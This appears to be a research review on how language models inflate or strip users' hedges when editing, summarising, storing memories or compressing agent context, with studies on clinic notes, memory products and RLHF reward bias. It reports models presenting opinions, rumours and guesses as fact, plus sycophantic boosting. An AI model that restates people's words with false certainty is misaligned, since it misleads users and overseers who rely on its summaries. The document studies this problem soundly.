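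A general revision by GPT-5 mini strengthened a claim in a different way, by presenting a student's opinion as a finding. The student had written that both sides made valid points but that the benefits of self-driving cars came to the forefront. In the revision, "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks, though nobody had made such an assessment. The model also removed the words "Those for self-driving cars argue", which had attributed the claims about accidents and traffic to supporters of the cars.

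Abdulhai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate large changes, so they don't show how often models drop hedges. The researchers compared the essays' overall meaning, vocabulary, emotional language and grammar, but not their certainty. Their closest measure is pronoun use, which fell by 31 to 56 percent even in minimal edits. "I think" and "I feel" contain pronouns, so the models probably removed some of these hedges, but they may also have removed statements of certainty such as "I am certain".

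### Neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 had the model write less than 40 percent of the text or none of it, and the other 27 were heavy users.

The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays written without a model had been neutral, the heavy users' share would have been about 51 percent.

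Making a text more neutral is different from making it more certain. If a model replaced "I think money might make people a little happier" with "Money clearly has both benefits and drawbacks," the confidently worded replacement would remove the writer's tentative opinion. Comparing the certainty of the two sentences would make little sense, though, because they make different claims. The 68.9 percent figure is therefore evidence that heavy users' essays expressed fewer opinions, but not that they expressed opinions more or less firmly.

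It is also unclear how much of the difference the model caused. The researchers randomized access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. A writer may therefore accept an edited text without checking whether it still expresses their view.

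### Hedges and boosters in polished essays

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, counted hedges and boosters. They had four models polish each of 106 essays by students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan with upper-intermediate English. The essays were about part-time jobs for students or a ban on smoking in public places. The first two columns below give the average number of markers per thousand words, and the third gives the ratio between them.

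| Version | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 7.97 | 9.26 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.68 | 8.59 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 | 7.21 | 1.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 6.50 | 7.36 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.98 | 4.91 | 0.81 |

Gemini halved the students' hedges, GPT-4o kept about as many, and DeepSeek added some. All four models reduced the boosters. The ratio of hedges to boosters rose with DeepSeek and GPT-4o and changed little with the other two, so the counts do not suggest a general move towards certainty. Hedging also varied widely among the original essays, with a standard deviation of 8.62, larger than the average. Liu and Zhu do not test whether the smaller differences could be due to chance.

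Hedge counts alone cannot show whether an essay became more certain. Gemini removed many hedges, but it also removed boosters. If a model shortens "I think smoking is definitely harmful" to "Smoking is harmful", it drops one of each, and readers could disagree about which sentence sounds surer. The number of hedges per thousand words also depends on the essay's length. If a model kept all eight hedges in a thousand-word essay but expanded the essay to 1,300 words, the rate would fall to about six.

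Liu and Zhu also count "must" as a booster, but in "smoking must be banned" it expresses an obligation. Replacing it with "should" would lower the booster count without making the writer less sure that smoking is harmful.

The individual edits are just as hard to classify. Qwen changed one student's "I am for" to "I strongly advocate", which plainly strengthens the opinion. It also changed "I feel it is not advisable" to "I do not generally advise". Liu and Zhu read this as a firmer, more official statement, and the edit does remove "I feel". But "generally" allows exceptions the student had not mentioned, so the claim is also narrower.

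The prompt specified the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", which Liu and Zhu acknowledge may have affected the results. Hyland found that research articles contain many hedges, so a request for academic style could make a model more likely to keep them. A request for a short, confident email might make it more likely to remove them.

### Clinic notes

Some doctors now use software that records and transcribes an appointment, then has a model draft the clinical note. The doctor edits the draft before it enters the patient's record. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes across 62,811 sections of notes from University of California clinics that were trying two such products.

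The main comparison covered sentences that clinicians had reworded, not those they had deleted or written from scratch. The researchers searched both versions of each sentence for 536 terms from published lists of hedges.

| Hedging in the reworded text | Sections |
|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 |
| Only after editing | 4,803 |
| Only before editing | 3,135 |
| Before and after editing | 1,953 |

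Clinicians were therefore more likely to add hedging than to remove it. Zhou and colleagues also labelled each term by whether it made a text more or less certain. By that measure, edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

Much of this difference may come from clinicians adding detail. The number of listed terms in the reworded text rose by 49 percent, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the text became 43 percent longer, so the rate per word barely changed. The list also has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so adding text of any kind is more likely to make a section seem less certain than more certain.

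The listed terms include "or" and "if", which would flag even a plain instruction such as "return if the pain gets worse". One or both of these words appear in eight of the ten most common substitutions. The most common substitution is clearer evidence, because clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times. They also changed "likely" to "possible" 20 times, and neither reverse change is among the top ten. In those sentences, at least, they wanted less certainty than the draft expressed.

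The researchers did not compare the drafts with what people said in the appointments, so these findings don't show how often the model had dropped a hedge. If a draft says "the headaches are due to the new pills" and the doctor inserts "probably", the edit may restore a word the doctor said aloud, or the doctor may have spoken without a hedge and become more cautious in writing. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that phrases such as "low suspicion" could protect them legally.

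The comparison would also miss a dropped hedge that the doctor did not notice, because the draft and the final note would contain the same overconfident sentence. Patients' hedges may be especially easy to miss, because the doctor may remember the symptoms but not how sure the patient sounded. The researchers did not analyse patients' statements separately from doctors' judgments, so the results do not show what happened to patients' hedges, such as "I think it might be the pills".

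### Meetings and other recorded speech

Researchers who check meeting summaries have found both lost attributions and lost hedges. *TofuEval*, by Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), covers summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings by five models from 2023 or earlier. Professional linguists marked each sentence that the transcript did not support, and the researchers sorted the errors by type. Two of the types concern certainty or attribution:

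- **Stating opinion as fact.** One summary said that airlines had "forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one speaker's opinion.
- **Tense or modality error.** A judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but the summary said that the judge "has allowed" it.

The best of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made errors of any type in 8.8 percent of its sentences about the main topics of interviews and 4.4 percent of those about council meetings, so its rates for these two types must be lower. Newer models may do better or worse, and a linguist looking for unsupported statements might not flag a small change, such as from "might" to "may well".

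A summary of a council meeting or public consultation has to report many people's opinions at once, so it can also overstate how widely a view is held. If two residents said that a crossing might be dangerous, "Residents say the crossing is dangerous" keeps the attribution but drops their doubt and implies that the whole neighbourhood shares their view.

A meeting summary, though, can be more certain than a remark made in the meeting without being wrong. *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example about the cover of a remote control. A designer says "I think we should offer a few options" and suggests four colours, two colleagues agree, and the manager says "Let's go with that." A summary should report this as a decision, even though the designer hedged.

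An example from a recorded meeting is less clear. One participant suggested that "maybe" the remote could have a "broccoli squishy thing", and a person, not a model, wrote in the summary that part of the casing "will be made of a spongy material". That wording inflates the participants' certainty unless they later agreed on the material, so a fair check would have to follow the idea through the whole discussion.

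Some summarizers avoid the problem by leaving out tentative remarks. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts facts from a transcript, then writes the summary from the most relevant ones. In the first step, the model is instructed to filter out fillers such as "Mm-hmm" and hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". Applied to the headache message, this rule would discard the suspicion about the pills, which could be a useful clue for a doctor. Certainty distortion would not capture this loss, because it compares only claims that appear in both texts.

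Summaries can also replace one style of hedging with another. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model, Qwen2 (7B), summarize the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "might", "I wonder" and "I feel that", became much rarer, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were not simply more assertive.

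Users tend to write to an assistant in a conversational style, so their hedges may be the kind that a summary is most likely to lose. Replacing a conversational hedge with a formal one can also lose information. "I feel that the pills are to blame" makes clear that the doubt and the opinion are the speaker's own, while "it is considered that the pills are to blame" sounds like the view of a profession. Wake and colleagues counted the two kinds of hedge separately and did not trace individual sentences, so their counts do not show how often summaries replaced conversational hedges with formal ones.

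### Summaries of conversations with an assistant

The closest evidence on chat users comes from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama 3.3 (70B) summarized 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Trained annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. In 20.8 percent of the summaries, or about 40, at least one sentence presented as fact something a speaker had said.

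The model often stated a user's claim as fact at the start of a summary, where it gave the user's reason for asking. In one example, a user choosing television programmes says "I don't have that much time", and the model wrote that the user did not have enough time to watch the shows. The user is probably right. But if the same model wrote that a user's father "has been getting headaches from his new pills", a reader could not tell that this was only the user's account.

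The 20.8 percent figure measures lost attribution, not lost hedges. "The user's dad had two headaches last week" would count as an error because it does not say who reported the headaches, even though it is as certain as the original. Some of the errors concern the assistant's statements, such as when the assistant says it is looking up a recipe and the summary claims that it looked one up. Ramnath and colleagues call this kind of error subjective and consider it acceptable when little is at stake.

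The study counts exaggeration under a different heading, "changed meaning", which also covers questions turned into statements and misunderstood idioms, so it gives no separate rate for strengthened claims. Models were also poor at finding these errors. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 78 percent at deciding whether a summary presented a remark as fact, but only 55 percent at deciding whether it had changed the meaning (chance is 50 percent).

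### Reflecting a client's words

Counsellors deliberately paraphrase what their clients say. In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, these paraphrases are called reflections. If a client says, "I might be drinking a bit more than I should," a simple reflection stays close to the words: "You may be drinking a little more than you'd like." A complex reflection adds a meaning or feeling that the client has not stated: "You're worried about where this is heading."

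The complex reflection drops "might" and adds a worry. In counselling this can be useful, because the client can reject the guess or explain further. Counsellors sometimes overstate what a client said so that the client will qualify it, or understate it so that the client will say more. The complex reflection would be a poor entry in a medical record, because the client might never see it to correct it.

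Several teams have given models real client remarks and compared their replies with human counsellors'. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a test on 34 clinical transcripts, reports that the models used an unnaturally high proportion of complex reflections. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) describes a similar preference in GPT-4 and warns that using too few simple reflections could lead it to miss important details of a client's life. *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (2024) also distinguishes simple from complex reflections in comparing human and model replies in 12 transcripts.

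These results show that models often go beyond a client's words, but not whether they overstate or understate what the client said. The coding scheme counts both "You're worried about where this is heading" and "Part of you wonders about it" as complex reflections, although the first overstates the client's concern if the client was only wondering, and the second could understate it. To learn whether overstatement or understatement is more common, someone would have to compare the certainty of each reflection with that of the client's remark.

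### The missing test on chat users

There appears to be no published measurement of how often an assistant changes a user's certainty when it paraphrases them in an ordinary reply. The pairwise judge that Belem and colleagues built for scientific and medical text could supply most of the method. An experiment might run as follows:

1. Recruit people who are willing to share real messages about their health, work or personal plans. Before they see a reply, ask them how sure they are of each main claim.
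2. Make several versions of each message that differ only in certainty, such as "the pills are giving him headaches", "the pills might be giving him headaches" and "I think the pills might be giving him headaches".
3. Give each version to several assistants and let them answer normally. Asking for a paraphrase could make them more careful than usual.
4. Have people mark every sentence in a reply that restates the user's claim. Compare its certainty with the original in both orders, and record lost attributions and changes in scope separately.
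5. Show the restatements to the users and ask whether each makes them sound more sure than they were, less sure or about right.

The users' answers matter because only they know whether "I think" expressed doubt or was merely polite. The experiment should also include some faithful restatements written by people, to measure how often the judge reports a difference that isn't there. Giving some of the messages to human helpers would show whether assistants do worse than people.

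The fourth step requires care because a reply can mix a restatement with the assistant's own opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models replying to opinion posts from Reddit used boosters most densely when they agreed with the user or took no clear position, and hedged more when they disagreed. "As you said, it's clearly the pills" should count as a restatement, but simple agreement should not.

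The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 60 percent of the changes assistants make to claims strengthen them and 40 percent weaken them. Researchers would need about 200 changed restatements to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even split. If assistants changed one restatement in five, researchers would have to collect about 1,000 restatements for each assistant, and more if many came from the same users.

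## What happens to tentative remarks stored in an assistant's memory?

Memory software sometimes stores a tentative remark as a plain fact, and the assistant that later reads the note usually cannot tell that the remark was tentative. In small tests, the software dropped the uncertainty from rumours and secondhand claims more often than from claims with "probably". The evidence comes mostly from invented conversations and old business email, so it does not show how often popular chat assistants change what their users said.

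### From a remark to a stored note

Memory systems differ, but many follow similar steps. Suppose that a user has sent the headache message and the conversation has ended.

1. A model reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. It might write "Father gets headaches from new medication."
2. The software compares the new note with older ones and may merge them or replace one.
3. It stores the note, often together with an embedding, the series of numbers that represents its meaning.
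4. A month later, the user asks for help with a letter to the father's doctor. The software searches for notes whose embeddings are close to that of the request.
5. It adds the notes it finds to the model's prompt, and the model drafts the letter from them.

A memory system may return very little of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations of up to four turns per speaker through three commercial memory systems. On one set of conversations, the mem0 system returned an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens.

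Hedges are most likely to be lost in the first step, extraction. The extraction prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) asked for "durable facts" as "short standalone statements" that a later agent could rely on. A model that follows such a prompt closely may drop a suspicion because it is not a durable fact, and may drop "I think" because it makes little sense in a statement separated from its speaker.

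Extraction can also make a claim look more settled by leaving out someone else's objection. In the simulated conversations, where users expressed a mistaken belief, Bensal and colleagues found that the notes tended to keep the belief but lose the context that corrected it. They then asked GPT-5.2 moral questions that it could answer correctly without any context. It switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2 percent when it had mem0's notes. On science questions the rise was much smaller, from 1.1 to 3.5 percent. The wording that introduced the notes also affected the answers, so the missing context does not explain the whole increase.

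When the simulated assistant challenged the user's moral belief instead of supporting it, the rate of wrong answers fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with the memory system Zep, but only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent with another, mem0. If the user then accepted the correction, mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent. Mem0's notes apparently recorded a user's change of mind much better than an assistant's disagreement.

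### Why the loss is hard to notice

A later model can tell that a stored note left out a hedge only if the software also kept the conversation. Some assistants let users read and delete their stored notes, but a user who sees "Father gets headaches from new medication" a month later may not remember writing "might".

Searching the stored notes does not reveal the loss either. Kwon compared the embedding of "Alice's clearance is admin" with those of similar sentences. Versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" had similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, and an equally confident paraphrase had 0.90. A search would therefore find hedged and unhedged notes about equally easily. A simple classifier could still tell hedged from confident sentences using the embeddings alone, so embedding a note preserves its hedge, and the loss happens when the remark is rewritten.

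Leaving the doubt out of a note can also keep the assistant from finding evidence against the claim. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that repeatedly gets no answer from an online service. The service may be broken or only temporarily busy, but the assistant stores the conclusion that it failed. The assistant then avoids the service and never sees that it works again. Similarly, an assistant whose note gives the pills as the cause might not ask whether the father has been sleeping badly. The assistant cannot reconstruct the discarded alternatives from the note, as Liao and colleagues point out, so it would need new evidence.

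### Tests of memory products

Kwon compared mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations, with a store that kept every message word for word. The test used remarks that someone called Alice had become an "admin", a user with wide access to a computer system. One remark came in passing, between a mention of a broken coffee machine and "anyway talk soon". mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

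Both products turned the remark into a confident fact in all ten trials by Kwon's measure, and the word-for-word store never did. This is weak evidence about hedges because the five versions of the remark listed in the paper, which Kwon calls hedged, are casual in tone but state the promotion without hedging. The measure counted a note as changed if it lacked attribution words such as "said" or "user:". The word-for-word store put "user:" before each message, so it would have scored zero whatever the message contained. The comparison does show that the products removed the speaker and the conversational setting.

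A smaller test did use tentative remarks. Kwon gave remarks about twelve people to Zep, which stores facts as a network of links between people and things and keeps the original message alongside them.

| Type of remark | Stored as a flat fact |
|---|---|
| "Probably an admin" | 0 of 12 |
| "Rumor has it" that the person was promoted | 11 of 12 |
| A claim attributed to somebody | 12 of 12 |

If Zep treats "might" the way it treats "probably", it would keep the doubt in "the pills might be giving him headaches". But it could turn "my neighbour says these pills cause headaches" into "these pills cause headaches", dropping the neighbour.

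In the FACTWASH study, Kwon also gave mem0 ten remarks containing hedged hearsay. mem0 stored notes for eight, and the FACTWASH tool flagged five of those notes. mem0 stored "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" as "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", dropping "Rumor has it" and adding a date.

The five-of-eight figure is rough because the tool misses some lost hedges and also raises false alarms, wrongly flagging one of five notes based on confident remarks. It doesn't check for weakened claims, so the run gives no ratio of inflation to deflation. Extraction also varies between runs. Given the same remark twice, mem0 stored nothing one time and produced the clearest example of a rumour turned into a fact the other time.

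### Does an assistant act differently on a hedged note?

Dropping a hedge matters more if the assistant would have heeded it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested this by giving five models the false claim that Alice, who could only view files, was an admin. Each model acted as a security officer who could grant a request, deny it or refer it to someone else. The claim went directly into the prompt, so no memory system could alter it. The table shows the share of requests that models wrongly granted, from the lowest model to the highest.

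| Wording of the false claim | Wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, from "the system of record" | 81% |
| The same claim, from an unnamed user | 47–81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded as an admin "but never verified" | 0–1% |

The flat claim would have allowed 81 percent of the requests, and every model granted all of those, so 81 percent amounts to full belief.

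Trusting a system of record is reasonable, and the models could not detect that the record was invented. A greater concern is that four of the five gave an unnamed user's word the same or almost the same weight. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it clearly less, at 47 percent. Keeping "a user states" in a note may therefore help a human reader but do little to make a model cautious.

Most hedges made a large difference. The average for "probably", "may" and "might" together was at most 13 percent for any model, so nearly all the wrong decisions in that group came from "probably". Since "probably" is the strongest of the three words, treating it differently is not necessarily a mistake.

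The word "reportedly" had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually noted in its reasoning that nobody had verified the claim, but it granted the request anyway. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (70B) never mentioned the doubt, and their reasoning treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin", again dropping a hedge.

When Alice was an admin but the prompt described her without hedging as a viewer, all three models in that test refused her legitimate requests, so they were not simply inclined to approve requests. When the prompt described her as "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama referred the decision to someone else, while GPT-4o mini still refused.

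Hedging had a weaker effect in a second task, in which the models approved spending from an inflated budget. When the budget figure was stated without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38 percent of requests, no matter who had supplied the figure. Adding "probably" lowered this to 5 percent for Haiku, but the other four models stayed between 30 and 38 percent. Adding a note that nobody had ever checked the figure lowered the rates to 5 percent or less.

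Kwon invented all these cases and collected 72 decisions per model for each wording in the first task and 40 in the second. The results show that a hedge can change what a model does, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. No comparable test covers advice about headaches, where a model would have its own medical knowledge to weigh against the note.

### Remarks that were once true

A note can mislead even if it was accurate when the assistant wrote it. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem on conversations in which somebody mentioned that Alice was an admin, then talked about other things. Alice later lost that status. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not wrongly grant any of her 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with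 LangMem's.

The notes went wrong because the world changed, though Kwon treats this as another case of manufactured confidence. A word-for-word copy of the remark would also have gone out of date, and Kwon did not test one here. Clearer dates could help. The note from mem0 gave an approximate date for the promotion, while LangMem's used "last week", which a reader in November could take to mean a week in November.

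The same could happen with the headache message. If the father stops taking the pills and nobody tells the assistant, a note that he "is taking new medication" will still look current. The assistant could then blame next month's headaches on pills he no longer takes.

### What makes a stored note wrong?

Losing a hedge is one of several ways a note can go wrong, and it was rare in business email. For the FACTWASH study, Kwon ran a general extraction prompt over email threads from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public. This produced 1,415 notes. Kwon labelled 101 of them without seeing the tool's verdicts, and 94 of the labels were usable.

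Kwon judged 29 notes misleading. In 27 of these, the model had misstated, invented or inferred a claim, and only two had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim. In one email, someone asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report. The model's note was "Lynn works with Steve in logistics," though nobody had made that claim, with or without a hedge.

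Kwon then sorted 20 misleading notes from conversations written to contain hearsay.

| Source of the notes | Misleading notes | Lost a hedge, attribution, negation or limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with hearsay | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Business email | 29 | 2 | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the misleading notes only, so they do not mean that memory systems strengthen 55 percent of what people say in conversation. The email labels also cannot be scaled up directly to all 1,415 notes, because Kwon labelled a larger proportion of the notes that the tool had flagged than of the others.

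The difference between the two sources is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Kwon was the only labeller and gave the same label to 28 of 40 notes on a second reading. The conversations were designed to contain rumours, so Kwon regards 55 percent as an upper limit for that kind of text. Everyday messages to an assistant probably contain more guesses than business email and fewer rumours than Kwon's conversations, but nobody has labelled a set of them.

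### Inventing a fact about the user

Strengthening a remark differs from inventing a fact because it starts from something the user said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes memories, which record what a user stated, from inferences, which go beyond it. For example, if someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, an assistant could store the request or infer something about the person's health and relationship with their manager.

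The note "The new pills are giving the user's father headaches" overstates a suspicion the user expressed in the headache message, while "The user is the father's main carer" adds a claim that isn't in the message. Adding "may" to the second note would make it more tentative, but the message still wouldn't support it.

The largest count of unsupported claims about users comes from Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked for six kinds of personal text, such as a dating profile or a birthday gift idea. A separate model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four groups:

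- **Grounded:** the claim restates a fact, as when a user who went climbing and found it "amazing" is said to enjoy climbing.
- **Reasonable:** it takes one common-sense step, as when a user who is up at 4 a.m. watching anime "might be a night owl".
- **Stereotype:** it relies on a group, as when a software engineer is said to have a modern, functional flat.
- **Fabricated:** it has no support, as when the climber is said to want a partner who shares a "passion for adventure".

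Depending on the model, the last two groups made up 35 to 49 percent of claims. A human labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim went too far.

The tasks strongly encouraged invention, though. The rate was 58 percent when the user asked the model to describe a home it knew nothing about, and 27 percent for the gift. A convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements, and the three facts included none. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and mark which claims were stated, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the answers incorrect. So the models could often tell evidence from guesswork when the task required it.

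The study does not measure whether claims become stronger than what the user said. In its own example of a grounded claim, one enjoyable outing becomes a lasting taste, much as two headaches become a habit in "he gets two a week". The main test also covers text written for the user rather than stored notes.

Sun and colleagues ran a small memory test with two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. They still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4 nano ended with about as many attributes as it began with, because it replaced most of them every round.

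### Compressing a long conversation

An assistant may also lose a user's doubt when a conversation is too long to process whole. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes the usual procedure for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When the text reaches a set length, the program keeps the original instructions and the latest exchange word for word and replaces everything in between with a summary written by a model. The next time, the model summarizes the old summary along with the new material. Each round can therefore remove a hedge that the previous one kept, as in the repeated radiology paraphrases.

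Summaries of this kind also contain plans. Min and Chen collected 29 published compression prompts and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. One of these, from a program called OpenClaw, requires sections for decisions, unfinished tasks and unanswered requests. It includes instructions to copy file names, dates and web addresses exactly and to keep track of who said what, but none about preserving doubt.

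A summary can turn a guess about what the user wants into an instruction. In one test, a user asked the agent to send a friend, Leslie, some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending Leslie "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including some Leslie had not asked for. The user had not hedged, but the summary presented one interpretation of the request as certain.

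Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The results of the agent's earlier actions supported four of these entries, contradicted three and gave no support for the other 22. The most common problem, in 15 runs, was that the summary changed the meaning of the task when restating it.

These figures do not mean that summaries caused 83 percent of failures. Because agents are supposed to follow their summaries, many successful runs would also trace back to an entry. The 35 runs came from only ten scenarios, one of which produced nine of the failures, and language models did the tracing. Unsupported entries can also be correct. The user's instructions did not count as support, so a correct restatement of the task could be labeled unsupported. In a separate check, 92 percent of supported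 entries and 91 percent of unsupported ones were correct.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at certainty. They took 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three attempts and interrupted each one partway. One of 12 models then compressed the work so far to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from that summary. The agent completed 68.5 percent of the tasks when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries.

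The researchers had a model compare the summaries from failed attempts with the original text. One error they checked for was "premature commitment", in which a summary presents an open hypothesis as settled without new evidence. This error appeared in 57 percent of the attempts that failed early and 46 percent of those that ran out of steps. The opposite error, dropping or reopening a question the agent had already settled, appeared in none of the attempts that failed early and 3.6 percent of those that ran out of steps.

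Chen and colleagues report these rates only for failed attempts, so the same errors may be common in successful ones too. In one task they examined closely, though, all 12 summaries kept the central fact. Quick successes and attempts that ran out of steps differed in how certain that fact seemed in the summary.

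## Why do models strengthen claims?

Nobody has yet shown why models strengthen claims when they restate them. Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of the evidence comes from models answering questions or grading text rather than rewriting someone else's words.

Chance is not a good explanation, because models still strengthen many sentences when their token choices aren't random. A model usually picks tokens with some randomness, so it could drop a "might" by accident. Belem and colleagues removed this randomness with greedy decoding, a setting in which the model always picks the most probable token. On the scientific tasks, certainty then changed more often, and most of the extra changes were increases.

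### Does the model believe the claim?

A model may rate some claims as more likely to be true than others because of its training text. If these ratings caused the changes in certainty, models would strengthen the claims they rate as likely and weaken the ones they rate as unlikely.

Belem and colleagues used the scientific findings to test whether models strengthen claims because they believe them. They asked each model for its view of each claim and scored the answer on a scale from opposition to support. They then compared the score with the direction and size of the change in certainty. Kendall's τ was about −0.1, but it would be clearly positive if belief were the main cause.

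The test has a weakness, because all the claims were published findings. If a model accepts nearly all of them, its belief varies too little to predict anything. Belief matters when a model firmly rejects a claim. Zahraei and colleagues found that models' summaries weakened or even reversed such claims. Belief may therefore explain why models weaken some claims, but it poorly explains why they strengthen ordinary findings.

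Belem and colleagues suggest an explanation based on familiarity, which is different from belief. A model may have seen many sentences like a given scientific finding and may reuse their usual phrasing. A radiology sentence describes one patient who does not appear in the training data, which could explain why certainty changed less often in the radiology text. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the prompts for the two kinds of text also differed. The headache message falls between the two, because the training data contains nothing about this father but probably includes "medication causes headaches" many times.

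### Habits of genre

During pretraining, a model learns how people write in different genres. Science journalists often state findings firmly, while radiologists have standard ways to express degrees of doubt. If models learn these habits, they should strengthen claims most when they write science news and least when they reword X-ray reports.

The rates fit this prediction, since all five models in the main experiment changed certainty more often in news rewrites than in paraphrases. But most models also strengthened claims in plain paraphrases, where the prompts named no genre. The radiology results don't fit well either. The conventions of radiology should have led models to keep the hedges, yet most models strengthened more of those sentences than they weakened.

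Another problem with this explanation is that science journalists strengthened and weakened findings about equally in the pairs that Wührl and colleagues graded. A model that had learned to change certainty as journalists do would do the same. Models may have learned more from headlines than from full articles, but nobody has tested that.

Models could also strengthen claims by paraphrasing in their default style. Assistants often explain things, so this style may resemble a textbook's, with fewer hedges than a research article. If so, asking a model to paraphrase in the original researcher's voice should reduce the strengthening.

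### Pressure to be short

Hedges are easy to cut because they add little information about the topic. "I think the pills might be giving him headaches" and "The pills are giving him headaches" include the same person, problem and suspected cause. A model writing concisely may keep those details and drop "I think" and "might".

Brevity cannot be the only cause of strengthening, because claims were also strengthened in news rewrites that were almost exactly as long as the source. Shortening can also make a sentence less certain, since "clearly" is as easy to cut as "perhaps". Brevity should therefore produce inflation mainly in text that has more hedges than boosters, such as a worried user's guess about a symptom. It probably matters most in memory notes and compressed conversations, where models are instructed to keep the text short. No experiment appears to have varied the length of such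 notes and measured their certainty.

### Does post-training reward confident wording?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common kind of post-training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the assistant will learn to hedge less, and it may also leave out users' hedges when it restates what they said.

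Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that RLHF made early models express more certainty. They compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions. Before RLHF, the models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and afterwards the pattern reversed. A version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers still expressed doubt more often, which suggests that the change came from RLHF rather than from post-training in general.

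The researchers also gave a public reward model questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with differently worded responses. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" at 0.82 and expressions of doubt at −1.86.

People's choices showed a similar but much weaker pattern. In the comparisons behind that reward model, doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected answers and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. Part of the gap may arise simply because someone who writes "I'm not sure" is often less likely to be right.

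If this bias carries over to restatement, models should turn "might be giving" into "are giving" more often than into "are clearly giving". That would fit the many restatements that drop a hedge, but not Gemini's change from "show" to "proves".

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested the earlier reward model along with four more recent ones. Some of the answers, to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, because the reader at least has a warning. All five scored the confident wrong answer higher. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The two forms of each answer differed only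 in the hedge, so these results are better evidence of a bias than the counts from people's choices.

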